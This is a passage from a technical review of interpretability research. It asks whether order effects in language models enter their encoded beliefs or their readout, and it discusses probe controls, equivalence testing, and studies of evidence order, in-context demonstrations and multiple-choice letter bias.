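Training on one order prevents this. If the positive item always comes first, $h_2$ is always 1, so the probe cannot learn how to adjust for changes in it. With the usual penalty on large weights, the probe gives $h_2$ zero weight and learns $\hat y=h_1-1$. On states from the other order it then gives $y-2$, which reveals the bias. The table shows the results for items of +2 and −2, whose correct sum is 0. Each cell gives the value with the positive item first, then with the negative item first.

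| | Encoded belief value | Probe trained on both orders | Probe trained on positive-first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased state, $h=(y+z,\,z)$ | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Unbiased state, $h=(y,\,z)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Unlike the probe trained on both orders, the probe trained on one order can distinguish the two states, and it correctly gives a difference of 2 for the biased state. Accuracy after transfer would not reveal this difference. Every prediction in the new order is too low by 2, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC would still be perfect. The researcher has to compare the predicted values for the same items in both orders.

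A change in the probe's output can also mean that the probe doesn't transfer. Laubrock trained probes to tell AI-written texts from human ones, and measured their success by $d'$, roughly the number of standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. The median $d'$ was 2.66 for probes trained and tested on newspaper texts, and 1.35 for probes trained and tested on chat messages. When he applied the newspaper probe to chat messages in Gemma 3 models, the median was −0.46, so it tended to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Features typical of AI writing in newspapers were more typical of human writing in the chats.

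Reordering evidence changes a prompt much less than moving from newspapers to chats, but a probe could still rely on a feature that tracks the evidence in only one order. Training a probe on each order and testing it on the other would help check for this. If both probes rank cases well in the new order but their values shift consistently, a change in the model's belief value is the more likely explanation. If they rank cases poorly, the test provides little evidence about belief.

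### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe with many parameters can succeed partly by memorising its training data. The simplest check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on new cases, where accuracy should fall to chance. When Laubrock did this, the average AUC was 0.50. The test cases also have to be independent of the training cases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all states from one question on the same side of the train-test split because they are strongly correlated. For the same reason, all orders of one set of items should be on the same side.

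Ordinary label shuffling doesn't control for order. If the correct answer usually comes first in the training data, a probe can outperform one trained on shuffled labels just by detecting the order. Shuffling labels only among cases with the same order preserves the link between order and answer, so a probe trained on those labels shows how much of the accuracy comes from order alone.

A control task goes further by giving each type of input a random label that the probe has to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity, a measure that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, as

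$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Low selectivity means that the probe might have done equally well with an arbitrary pattern. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for the colours of objects looked successful in six models, but the control probes did at least as well in all of them. In one Llama model, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten predictions 88% of the time, compared with 96% for the control. But when the task was to name an object's category, probes on two Gemma models scored at least 93% and their controls at most 20%.

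These controls wouldn't have changed Lu and colleagues' main finding much, because their key-value probe worked almost perfectly on new random identifiers, which it could hardly have done by memorising. The weakness is in what the probe predicted.

### Testing whether two belief values are equal

Under the readout-level explanation, the belief value is the same in all orders, but failing to find a difference doesn't establish that. As *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) explains in another context, a non-significant result only fails to reject the hypothesis of no difference. There may be too little data to detect one.

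An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If $\mu$ is the true average difference between orders, the test has to reject two hypotheses:

$$H_{01}:\ \mu\le-\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{02}:\ \mu\ge+\Delta$$

At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

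The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the differences that matter in that study are 30 to 48 points. For order effects, it makes sense to set the margin relative to the change in the answer. Suppose reordering moves the answer by 1 nat and we set $\Delta$ at 0.1. If the probe's average difference is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.03, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08. This is within the margin, so we count the belief values as equivalent. With a standard error of 0.2, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.36. The difference still isn't significant, but the belief value could account for a third of the order effect.

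A detectable difference can also fall within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a test of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed between the two languages by up to 4.8 points, which was statistically significant but well inside the study's margin of 10. Similarly, if evidence order made a small but real change to the belief value, most of a large order effect would still come from the readout.

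When we average differences over many sets of items, we should always subtract in the same direction, for example the value with the positive item first minus the value with the negative item first. If we instead subtract order B from order A, and the positive item comes first in A only half the time, a consistent primacy effect will cancel out and the belief values for the two orders will look equal.

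A useless probe that gave every prompt the same value would pass the equivalence test, because the difference between orders would be exactly zero. A noisy probe's predictions tend to stay close to the average, so they also understate real differences, though less severely. The researcher therefore needs to show that the probe can detect a change as small as $\Delta$. One way is to keep the order fixed, strengthen one item of evidence by a known amount, and check that the probe's output changes by that amount.

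## Does the encoded belief change when the evidence is reordered?

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The models' task was to infer a traveller's preferences from a few flight choices. The researchers used probes to decode the models' conclusions with the choices in their original order and in a shuffled order, and found no significant difference. The encoded belief may still have changed, because a model with strong order effects would probably have produced the same result.

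### Learning a traveller's preferences

In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It then learns which flight the traveller preferred. The traveller has a hidden weight for each of the four features and always prefers the flight with the highest weighted sum. An ideal assistant holds a probability distribution over the possible weights $\theta$ and updates it after every round:

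$$P(\theta\mid d_1,\dots,d_i)\;\propto\;P(c_i\mid O_i,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of flights in round $i$, $c_i$ is the traveller's choice, and $d_i$ is the two together. Each round contributes one factor to a product, so reordering the rounds does not change the product.

The researchers mainly studied three versions of Gemma-2 9B from earlier work. The Bayes-trained version learned to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the mistakes the ideal assistant made while it was still uncertain. The oracle-trained version learned from the traveller's true choices. The third version, an unmodified baseline, matched the ideal assistant's recommendations about one time in three, the rate expected by chance.

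Linear probes then predicted the ideal assistant's belief about each weight after four rounds and after five. The belief after four rounds is the one needed for the last recommendation. The probe error in the table is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal belief and the belief decoded at the best layer, so zero is perfect. After four rounds, a probe that gave every value the same probability would have an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

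| | Bayes-trained | Oracle-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations matching the ideal assistant's | 84% | 69% |
| Probe error, belief after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probe error, belief after five rounds | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Effect of shuffling on probe error | p = 0.49 | p = 0.43 |

For the shuffled test, the researchers reordered the first four rounds and left the fifth in place. Accuracy didn't change significantly either. In the oracle-trained model, shuffling multiplied the odds of a match by 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.14. With a baseline accuracy of 69%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy between 65 and 72% after shuffling. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the beliefs of both models are invariant to the order of the evidence.

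### Why equal averages can hide changed beliefs

A p-value of 0.49 doesn't establish that shuffling the evidence leaves the probe error unchanged, which would need an equivalence test. The researchers also averaged the error over all 43 layers, including roughly the first 15, where no probe did better than a uniform guess. If shuffling changed the error by 0.10, but only in layers 15 to 25, the average would change by less than 0.03.

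The main problem is that comparing averages may not reveal order effects, however large the sample. If the researchers generated the flights for every round in the same way, the original order was already random, and shuffling it just gives another random order. Average accuracy and average probe error should then be the same in both test sets for any model, even one that remembers the fourth round and forgets the first three. That model's beliefs would change drastically whenever a different round came fourth, but they would be equally accurate on average.

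Equal errors don't imply equal beliefs in a single case either. Suppose the ideal assistant gives a 50% probability to the traveller disliking stops, and the model encodes 70% in one order and 30% in the other. The divergence from the ideal belief is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}=0.087$$

in the first order, and by symmetry it is the same in the second. Yet the encoded log-odds have moved by 1.69 nats, enough to reverse a recommendation.

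A better test would pair each trip with its shuffled version and compare the two decoded beliefs directly, instead of comparing each with the ideal. It would also count how often the recommendation changed. Without that count, we don't know whether these models have an order effect that needs explaining. Even a paired test could miss a difference in the hidden states, because a probe trained on randomly ordered trips can correct for an order bias in them.

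### From belief to recommendation

The study's interventions are more informative because they test whether the models use the belief the probes decode. For each feature, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the hidden states from the 500 training cases in which the ideal assistant held the strongest belief, for example that the traveller wants a short flight. They then blended this average equally with the model's own hidden states at 33 tokens after the fourth choice, in eight layers.

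They then checked how often the model changed or kept its recommendation as the ideal assistant would after the same change of belief. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%. The Bayes-trained model scored 77%, and 78% on the shuffled trips. The oracle-trained model scored 52%, so it made little use of the inserted belief.

In a preliminary run, the intervention produced 82% of the required changes when it covered 32 tokens after the choice, but only 24% when it covered four. The belief is evidently spread over many tokens, so comparing evidence orders at a single token could miss part of an order effect. The intervention also stopped working in the upper layers, although probes could still decode the belief there, so a comparison at those layers might measure a belief that no longer affects the answer.

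The researchers also exchanged beliefs between the models. The oracle-trained model's score rose from 52% to 61% when it was given the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, while the Bayes-trained model's score fell from 77% to 61% when it was given the oracle-trained model's. They infer that the Bayes-trained model encodes better beliefs and uses them better. That is plausible, but separate fine-tuning may also have led the two models to encode the same belief in slightly different directions, which would lower the score after any exchange. The researchers had also chosen the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model.

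They then replaced each model's readout with the ideal assistant's rule. They decoded the belief after four rounds, calculated the expected value of each flight in the fifth, and picked the best. For the Bayes-trained model, these picks matched the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the oracle-trained model, the figures were 78% and 69%, so that model encoded information that its recommendations didn't use. Versions based on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same contrast, with gains of 3 and 10 points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the two gains were similar, at 7 and 6 points.

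The same substitution could test order effects. A researcher would choose a trip for which shuffling the evidence changes the model's recommendation, decode the belief in each order, and apply the rule to both beliefs. If the rule's recommendation also changes, the beliefs differ enough to account for the order effect. If it stays the same, the bias probably enters after the model encodes the belief, provided the probe hasn't corrected it.

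Another experiment restricted the model's attention to test how the belief forms. When only the final recommendation could attend to all earlier rounds, the Bayes-trained model's accuracy fell from 84% to 68%. When each recommendation could attend only to the feedback just before it, accuracy fell to 56%. Both restrictions disturb the model, but the difference suggests that it combines the rounds near the end more than it carries a running belief from one to the next. This agrees with Li, Wu and colleagues' evidence that models re-read the text when they answer. In such a model, order could affect the belief by changing how much attention each round receives in that last step.

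### Where the order of demonstrations enters

Gao and Gao (2026) traced a gathering step of this kind in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompts contain up to twelve demonstrations, each a sentence followed by an invented label, such as "foo" for praise and "bar" for complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. The labels mean nothing by themselves, so all the evidence comes from the demonstrations, and their order shouldn't matter.

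In Qwen3-4B, the hidden state at each label stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 attention heads, which the researchers call readers, compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. These heads attend more to recent demonstrations. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first demonstration to the last, so, other things being equal, the last gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much weight as the first.

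Another 24 heads, called brakes, push the answer away from the label that appeared last. When Gao and Gao replaced the output of these heads with its average, the model favoured whichever label came last. With the brakes intact, reordering the twelve demonstrations left the average margin in favour of the correct label unchanged. But on half of the prompts the margin moved by more than one nat, a large change given that the average margin was 0.68. Averages like those in the flight study can therefore stay the same while individual answers shift considerably.

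Whether this counts as a change in the internal state depends on where we draw the line between that state and the readout. The states at the label tokens hold each piece of evidence separately, so if we draw the line there, the bias enters during readout, when the last token collects the labels. If we draw it at the last token, after the readers have acted, the belief value is already biased towards recent demonstrations, and the brakes then cancel part of that bias. No single layer cleanly separates these two steps, because the readers and the brakes occupy overlapping layers.

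The stored evidence could also depend on order. Gao and Gao measured how strongly the readers attend to early and late labels, but a difference in attention could come from either the positional encoding or a stronger record of the class at later labels. Comparing the stored class of the same demonstration in early and late positions would help distinguish these causes.

Behavioural studies of demonstration order mostly report changes in overall accuracy, which are often small. *Order Matters* (2025) found that Gemma-2 9B's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points when a fixed set of demonstrations was reordered, slightly less than the 1.5 points from choosing different demonstrations. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on general-knowledge questions with eight demonstrations. Averaging the model's answers over 16 random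 orders reduced the prediction error by only 0.0023 nats. By the usual approximation for small shifts, this corresponds to a typical change of about 0.07 nats in the log-probability of the correct answer.

Such small effects are compatible with the shifts of more than a nat in Qwen3-4B, because a model can answer many general-knowledge questions without demonstrations but needs them to learn what an invented label means. Order effects also depend on the type of task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that accuracy varied little between orders in classification tasks with many demonstrations, but that in reasoning tasks the variation grew with the number of demonstrations.

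### Models that record order and still answer correctly

In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) found that models whose answers change little when rules are reordered tend to have hidden states that do change with the order. Each problem lists rules such as $F(3)=7$ and $G(7)=-2$, along with irrelevant rules, and the model has to find $G(F(3))$, which is −2 in any order. She tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 problems, applying the same 50 rearrangements to every problem.

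To measure how clearly a model distinguishes the orders, she averaged its hidden states over all the tokens of the prompt. Let $h_{t,p}$ be this average for problem $t$ in order $p$ at a given layer, $\mu_p$ the mean over all $T$ problems in that order, and $\mu$ the mean over all $P$ orders. The permutation signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\frac1P\sum_{p}\lVert\mu_p-\mu\rVert^2}{\frac1{PT}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\lVert h_{t,p}-\mu_p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

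where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high when the typical states for different orders lie far apart compared with the spread of problems within one order. Tao averaged it over the layers and compared it with accuracy across the 16 models.

| Functions to apply | Irrelevant chains of rules | Rules in the prompt | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
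| 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 0.62 |

More accurate models tended to distinguish the orders more clearly. Controlling for model size left this correlation significant in the two settings with two functions, but reduced it to 0.47 (p = 0.078) with three functions. Seven of the 16 models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so the evidence is also weaker than 16 unrelated models would provide.

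These results count against the idea that a model needs order-free hidden states to answer well. They don't show that its belief about the answer changes with order, and the formula helps to explain why. Any set of states can be split as

$$h_{t,p}=\mu+\alpha_t+\beta_p+\gamma_{t,p}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is specific to the problem, $\beta_p$ is specific to the order, and $\gamma_{t,p}$ is whatever remains for that problem in that order. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the ratio is the average squared length of $\beta$ divided by the sum of those of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

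An answer that the model encodes identically in all orders is part of $\alpha$. If an order moves an irrelevant rule forward and shifts the model towards a wrong number, that shift is mostly part of $\gamma$, because the wrong number differs from problem to problem. The order effect that matters here is therefore counted as noise. With average squared lengths of 8 for $\alpha$, 2 for $\beta$ and 4 for $\gamma$, the ratio is 0.17. If the model stopped making order-dependent errors and $\gamma$ fell to zero, the ratio would rise to 0.25. Some of the correlation with accuracy could arise this way even if accurate models don't encode order more strongly.

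Averaging over the prompt's tokens is another problem, because the average can change with the order even if the last token, which produces the answer, encodes the same belief in every order. Before the first layer, the average is the same for every order in models with rotary encoding, since the prompt contains the same tokens. In later layers, each token's state depends on the tokens before it because of the causal mask, so the state over a $G$ that follows another $G$ can differ from the state over a $G$ that follows an $F$. Tao acknowledges that the ratio may capture superficial positional structure.

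### Following the answer through 120 orders

Differences in the hidden state between orders are more relevant if the answers differ too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Stable-RAG*, a study of question answering over five retrieved documents. They recorded the last token's hidden state just before the answer for all 120 possible document orders. With Llama 3 8B, even when the relevant document was fixed in first place, reordering the other four could produce a wrong answer on 50.8% of 1,000 questions, so the effect of order doesn't depend only on the relevant document's position.

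The researchers grouped the 120 states for each question into clusters of similar states. They then checked whether the answer from the state nearest each cluster's centre matched the answers from the other orders in that cluster. The scores below combine precision and recall, and a score of 100 would mean every cluster contains a single answer.

| Depth | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
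|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| Layer 16 | 81.3 | 79.6 |
| Layer 24 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| Last layer | 83.9 | 87.6 |

Random clusters would also score well on questions where most orders lead to the same answer, so the rise with depth is more informative than the scores themselves. A high score at the last layer is expected, because the model computes its next token from that state. But most of the rise had occurred by layer 16 in Llama, halfway through the network, and between layers 16 and 24 in Qwen. The last-token states for orders that lead to different answers had therefore begun to separate well before the final layers.

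This is evidence against the order effect arising entirely in the last few layers, where the model turns a finished result into a word. Much of the difference associated with the answer has appeared by layer 24, but most of it has yet to appear at layer 8, so the same order effect might count as readout-level if readout is taken to begin at layer 8. The divergence could also begin earlier, in the states at the document tokens, and reach the last token only in the middle layers.

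Hidden states can fall into different clusters without encoding different beliefs, because Zhang and colleagues clustered the full states, which also carry information about wording and order. In one of their results, a model that had answered "1913" to a question about the date of a British law replied, after further training, that the law was introduced in April 1913. The researchers attribute an increase in clusters on stable questions to such variety in wording. Their method also requires at least two clusters, so it would divide the states even if the belief were identical in all 120 orders.

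The further training taught the model to prefer the correct answer it gave most often across the orders. It reduced the number of clusters on the most order-sensitive questions. After this training, shuffling the documents in one benchmark lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 5.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the training was based on answers and could alter any layer, so we can't tell from its success whether it corrected the belief or the readout.

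### When the correct belief depends on order

An unchanged belief is only correct if the evidence is exchangeable. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They generated sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and determines the probability of each letter. The best prediction of the next letter requires a probability distribution $\eta$ over the current hidden state. After the letter $x$, this becomes

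$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The product of several matrices generally depends on their order, and so does the belief.

Suppose a process has two states, one that produces F 80% of the time and one that produces Q 80% of the time. After each letter, the process has a 10% chance of switching states. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is now in the F-producing state is 43% after F then Q, and 57% after Q then F. The later letter should count more here because the state has had less chance to change since that letter appeared. If the state never changed, the probability would be 50% in both orders.

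Balcells and colleagues gave six language models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 such processes, with no other description of the processes. Linear probes predicted the correct belief from the hidden states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers assigned the beliefs to the wrong positions in the sequence, the probes predicted almost nothing. For most processes, the probes also recovered more about beliefs based on long stretches of text from the original sequences than from sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before.

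The models also used this information. Replacing the encoded belief at the last ten letters moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief didn't. In most cases, a readout trained on the hidden states predicted the next letter better than the model's own output, so some of the encoded information didn't reach the output. The researchers chose processes that language models predict well, so the results may not extend to all such sequences.

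The encoded belief can therefore depend on order when it should, without the model having to reconstruct the changes step by step. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on descriptions of boxes whose contents change through operations. If the model worked through the operations layer by layer, probes should find the earlier contents in earlier layers and the later contents in later ones. The probes found no such sequence, even on examples where the model named the final contents correctly. The paper concludes that the model processes the operations in parallel.

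A general language model has to infer from the prompt whether the source of the evidence is stable or changing, which creates another possible source of order effects for exchangeable evidence. If the model treats a fixed coin as one whose bias may drift, it should give more weight to recent tosses, and its belief value will depend on their order. A mistaken assumption about the coin would then cause an order effect in the model's representation. Some results from Li, Wu and colleagues would fit this explanation. When models continued a sequence of tosses, a record of 64 tosses had only as much weight as 17 new tosses in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 to 7 in Qwen3-8B. But both models almost ignored the same new tosses when they continued the record on the same line, which an assumption of drift wouldn't explain.

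This uncertainty doesn't arise for a model trained only on exchangeable data. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) describes a small transformer trained from scratch on simulated regression problems. It had a causal mask and rotary encoding, so its design didn't guarantee the same answer in every order. Its predictions still came close to exact Bayesian inference, and the paper reports that reordering the data could have very little effect on them. The paper examined only the predictions, so we don't know whether the encoded belief was equally stable.

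Testing both cases together would make a null result more informative. A researcher could generate the same letters from a stable source and from a changing one, reorder them, and apply the same probing method to both. If the decoded belief moved by the right amount for the changing source, that would show the method can detect a dependence on order. Finding no movement for the stable source would then be much better evidence that the belief had stayed the same.

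## In multiple-choice questions, does order affect the choice or the letter that reports it?

Multiple-choice questions suggest a natural division between representation and readout, because to answer "B" a model has to choose an option and then find the letter beside it. Order could bias either step. The model may be more likely to choose an option because of its place in the list, or it may choose the same option in every order but be biased towards a particular letter when reporting it.

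Choosing an answer and finding its letter are separate skills for a language model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on general-knowledge questions and scored it in two ways, by the probability of the correct letter and by the probability of the correct option's text. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 26% of the time by letter, which is about chance, and 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The smaller model also failed when the question only asked which option repeated a given word, so it evidently had some knowledge that it couldn't report as a letter.

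### Moving letters and contents separately

Shuffling the options usually leaves the letters in alphabetical order, so an option that moves also changes letter. Ok and colleagues shuffled options this way, so when Phi-3-mini answered A to every version of their question about the energy a radiator gives off, it could have been favouring either the letter A or the first option. *PageRecall* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions from research literature, reports the same ambiguity. The system answered D to 22 of 50 questions, and D was always the last option.

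An experimenter can separate the two preferences only by moving the letters without the contents. The table shows what three simple models would answer to the radiator question. Compared with the first list, only the contents move in the second, only the letters move in the third, and both move in the fourth.

| | A heat, B light, C solar, D electrical | A electrical, B heat, C light, D solar | B heat, C light, A solar, D electrical | B electrical, C heat, A light, D solar |
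|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses "heat" | A | B | B | C |
| Always chooses the first option | A | A | B | B |
| Always answers A | A | A | A | A |

Moving only the contents of the options reveals a bias, but not whether the model favours the first option or the letter A. Moving only the letters distinguishes these two biases, but it doesn't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from one that knows the answer. The fourth list distinguishes both biases from each other and from knowing the answer.

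Ovcharov came close to testing the letters alone with the examination for judges, again hiding the questions. He replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits and kept the options in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so the letter A can't be why it chose that option so rarely. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which was 42% of the time with Latin letters, 48% with Cyrillic letters and 31% with digits. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends mainly on position and secondarily on the label, whereas Zheng and colleagues had attributed such biases to the letters themselves. However, the digit 1 comes first in its series just as A does, so Sonnet might be avoiding whichever label normally starts a list.

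Scrambled labels would test that possibility. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, used rare symbols with no natural order and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. In both cases the bias changed unpredictably between models, so neither explanation covers every model. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) describes a cleaner design for four options that varies labels and order in separate conditions. One label condition reverses the letters while the options stay in place. The order conditions use the sequences 1234, 2413, 4321 and 3142. Each option appears once in each position and directly follows every other option exactly once, so the design balances the effects of both position and neighbours.

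These tests can show whether a bias follows the position or the letter, but not which step produces it. A preference for the first option could arise when the model chooses an option, or when it reports the letter, if it tends to copy the first one in the list. Even a preference for A could affect the choice, because each letter comes before its option's text, so the tokens of that text can attend to it. Finding out which step is responsible requires looking at the model's hidden states.

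### The winning position appears before the letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined both steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy test and 100 colour questions that contain their own answer, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" They left out object names so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts, such as that bananas are yellow.

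The researchers first trained a linear probe to predict whether each option was correct from the hidden state at the line break after it. The probe's accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle of the network and stayed high to the end. A probe trained only on the science questions also picked the right option in every colour question, from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen. Both models therefore encode an evaluation of each option soon after reading it, in a form that carries over between tasks.

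Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the winner among all four options. They used states at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of the answer prefix (the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket). The winner was decodable in the middle layers at the line break, but became clearly decodable only in later layers at the answer prefix.

In an ordinary prompt the first option is always A, so this probe could have learned either "first" or "A". The researchers therefore reassigned the letters at random, kept the options in the same order, and applied the probe without retraining it. For example, a correct first option might now have the letter C. In the middle layers, the probe after the last option still indicated the first position, but its accuracy at predicting the new letter collapsed. In the late layers near the end of the answer prefix, the probe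 predicted the new letter almost perfectly but no longer identified the position.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select a winner by its position among the options and later convert that position into a letter. The arrangement of the states over the letters followed list order in Llama but changed substantially in Qwen when the letters were reassigned, so Qwen's states may mix position with alphabetical order.

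### Which of these states affect the answer?

Wong and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the models use what the probes find. They ran each model on a source prompt and on a target prompt in which either two letters or two options had changed places. Instead of replacing a whole hidden state $r$, they changed it only along the direction $w$ that the first probe had learned, where $w$ has length one:

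$$r_{\text{patched}}=r_{\text{target}}+\bigl(w\cdot r_{\text{source}}-w\cdot r_{\text{target}}\bigr)\,w$$

This gives the target state the source state's score for "this option is correct" and leaves the rest alone. The measure of success was how far the output score $\ell$ of the source prompt's correct letter moved towards its value in the source run:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}$$

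Zero means no effect and one means full recovery. If "white" is option A in the source and option B in the target, its score can go to the option with the same content (B, "white") or the same letter (A, now "grey"). The researchers tried both and repeated the test with whole states.

| | Score only, same content | Score only, same letter | Whole state, same content | Whole state, same letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
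| Llama, letters swapped | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama, options swapped | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letters swapped | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, options swapped | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

A score that meant only "this option is correct", whatever its letter, would produce nearly the same pattern in the first two columns as the letter-tied score that Wong and colleagues infer from them. Copying the score from "white" to "white" should change little, because "white" is correct in both prompts. Copying it to "grey" would mark "grey" as correct, and the model would then answer with the letter beside it, A. On this reading, the experiment shows that the evaluations stored after each option affect the choice, which matters more for order effects than a link to the letter would.

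The whole state at the end of an option seems to record the option's letter as well as this score. When the letters were swapped, moving the whole state for "white" from the prompt where it was A to the prompt where it was B pushed the answer back to A. Even so, the winner's letter can't yet be decoded after the last option.

The researchers also patched the directions that the four-way probe had learned. Inserting the source prompt's winner after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, while inserting it at the opening bracket, just before the model gives its letter, had a large effect. The lack of effect after the last option is uninformative when only the letters have changed places, because the winning position is the same in both prompts. But the effect there was also negligible when the options had changed places, and a model that used the stored position should then have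 changed its answer.

This weakens the claim that the model has already made its choice by the end of the list. The winning position can be decoded there, but the model may not use that representation. It could compare the separate evaluations again when it reaches the answer prefix, much as Li, Wu and colleagues found that models re-read a record of coin tosses.

### From a position to a letter

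Earlier studies focused on the last token, where the letter appears. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues traced 80% of the direct support for the correct letter to 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers. The most informative were the correct-letter heads, which attend from the last token to the correct option's letter and copy it into the output.

Three other heads, which the researchers call content gatherers, help determine which letter the correct-letter heads attend to. The content gatherers attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text, and replacing their output changed where the correct-letter heads attended. The most important gatherer had little direct effect on the answer but a large total effect, most of it through the correct-letter heads.

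The queries and keys of the correct-letter heads could be reduced to three dimensions without loss, and these dimensions partly represented an item's number in the list. When random capitals replaced A to D, patching this reduced attention pattern recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the heads also depended on the familiar letters. Other heads in Chinchilla mostly attended to one fixed letter, whichever option was correct. These heads could produce a letter preference in the readout, but the study didn't test this.

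In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same two steps at different layers. They copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another that had the correct option in a different position. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched to the source prompt's letter at layer 24, mainly because of a single attention head. When the correct position was the same but one prompt labeled the options with letters and the other with digits, the switch happened at layer 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

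Unusual labels made the second step visible. With the options labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate states first gave some probability to A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and then switched to the right label at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. With the usual letters as labels, Qwen also showed a preference for A at layer 20, which had mostly gone by layer 22. A preference for a letter can therefore appear in intermediate layers and disappear before the model answers.

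*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, separated position from letter more directly. Suppose the correct option is first in a prompt with options labeled A to D, and third in a prompt with options labeled Q, Z, R and X. Transferring only the position from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer C, while transferring only the letter should make it answer R. The researchers trained a method to find directions in the hidden state that would produce each result. At the best layer, answers matched the position prediction in 91 to 100% of cases across three models, and the letter prediction in 95 to 100%. When they transferred the whole hidden state, answers matched the position prediction less than half the time on average across layers, because both kinds of information moved together.

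In Gemma 2, the correct option's position was available first at that option's letter and then, in the middle layers, at the last token. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which uses the same tests, also reports that interventions work best at the letter in early layers and at the last token in late layers.

### GPT-2's preference for A

The closest study of an actual bias is *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024), which tested GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. It gave four versions of GPT-2 five multiple-choice tests in which A was never correct. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, answered A to at least 97.6% of the questions in every test. The smallest version answered A to between 32% and 63% of them, depending on the test. The preference persisted when random characters or words replaced the contents, so it didn't depend on the model finding the first option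 plausible.

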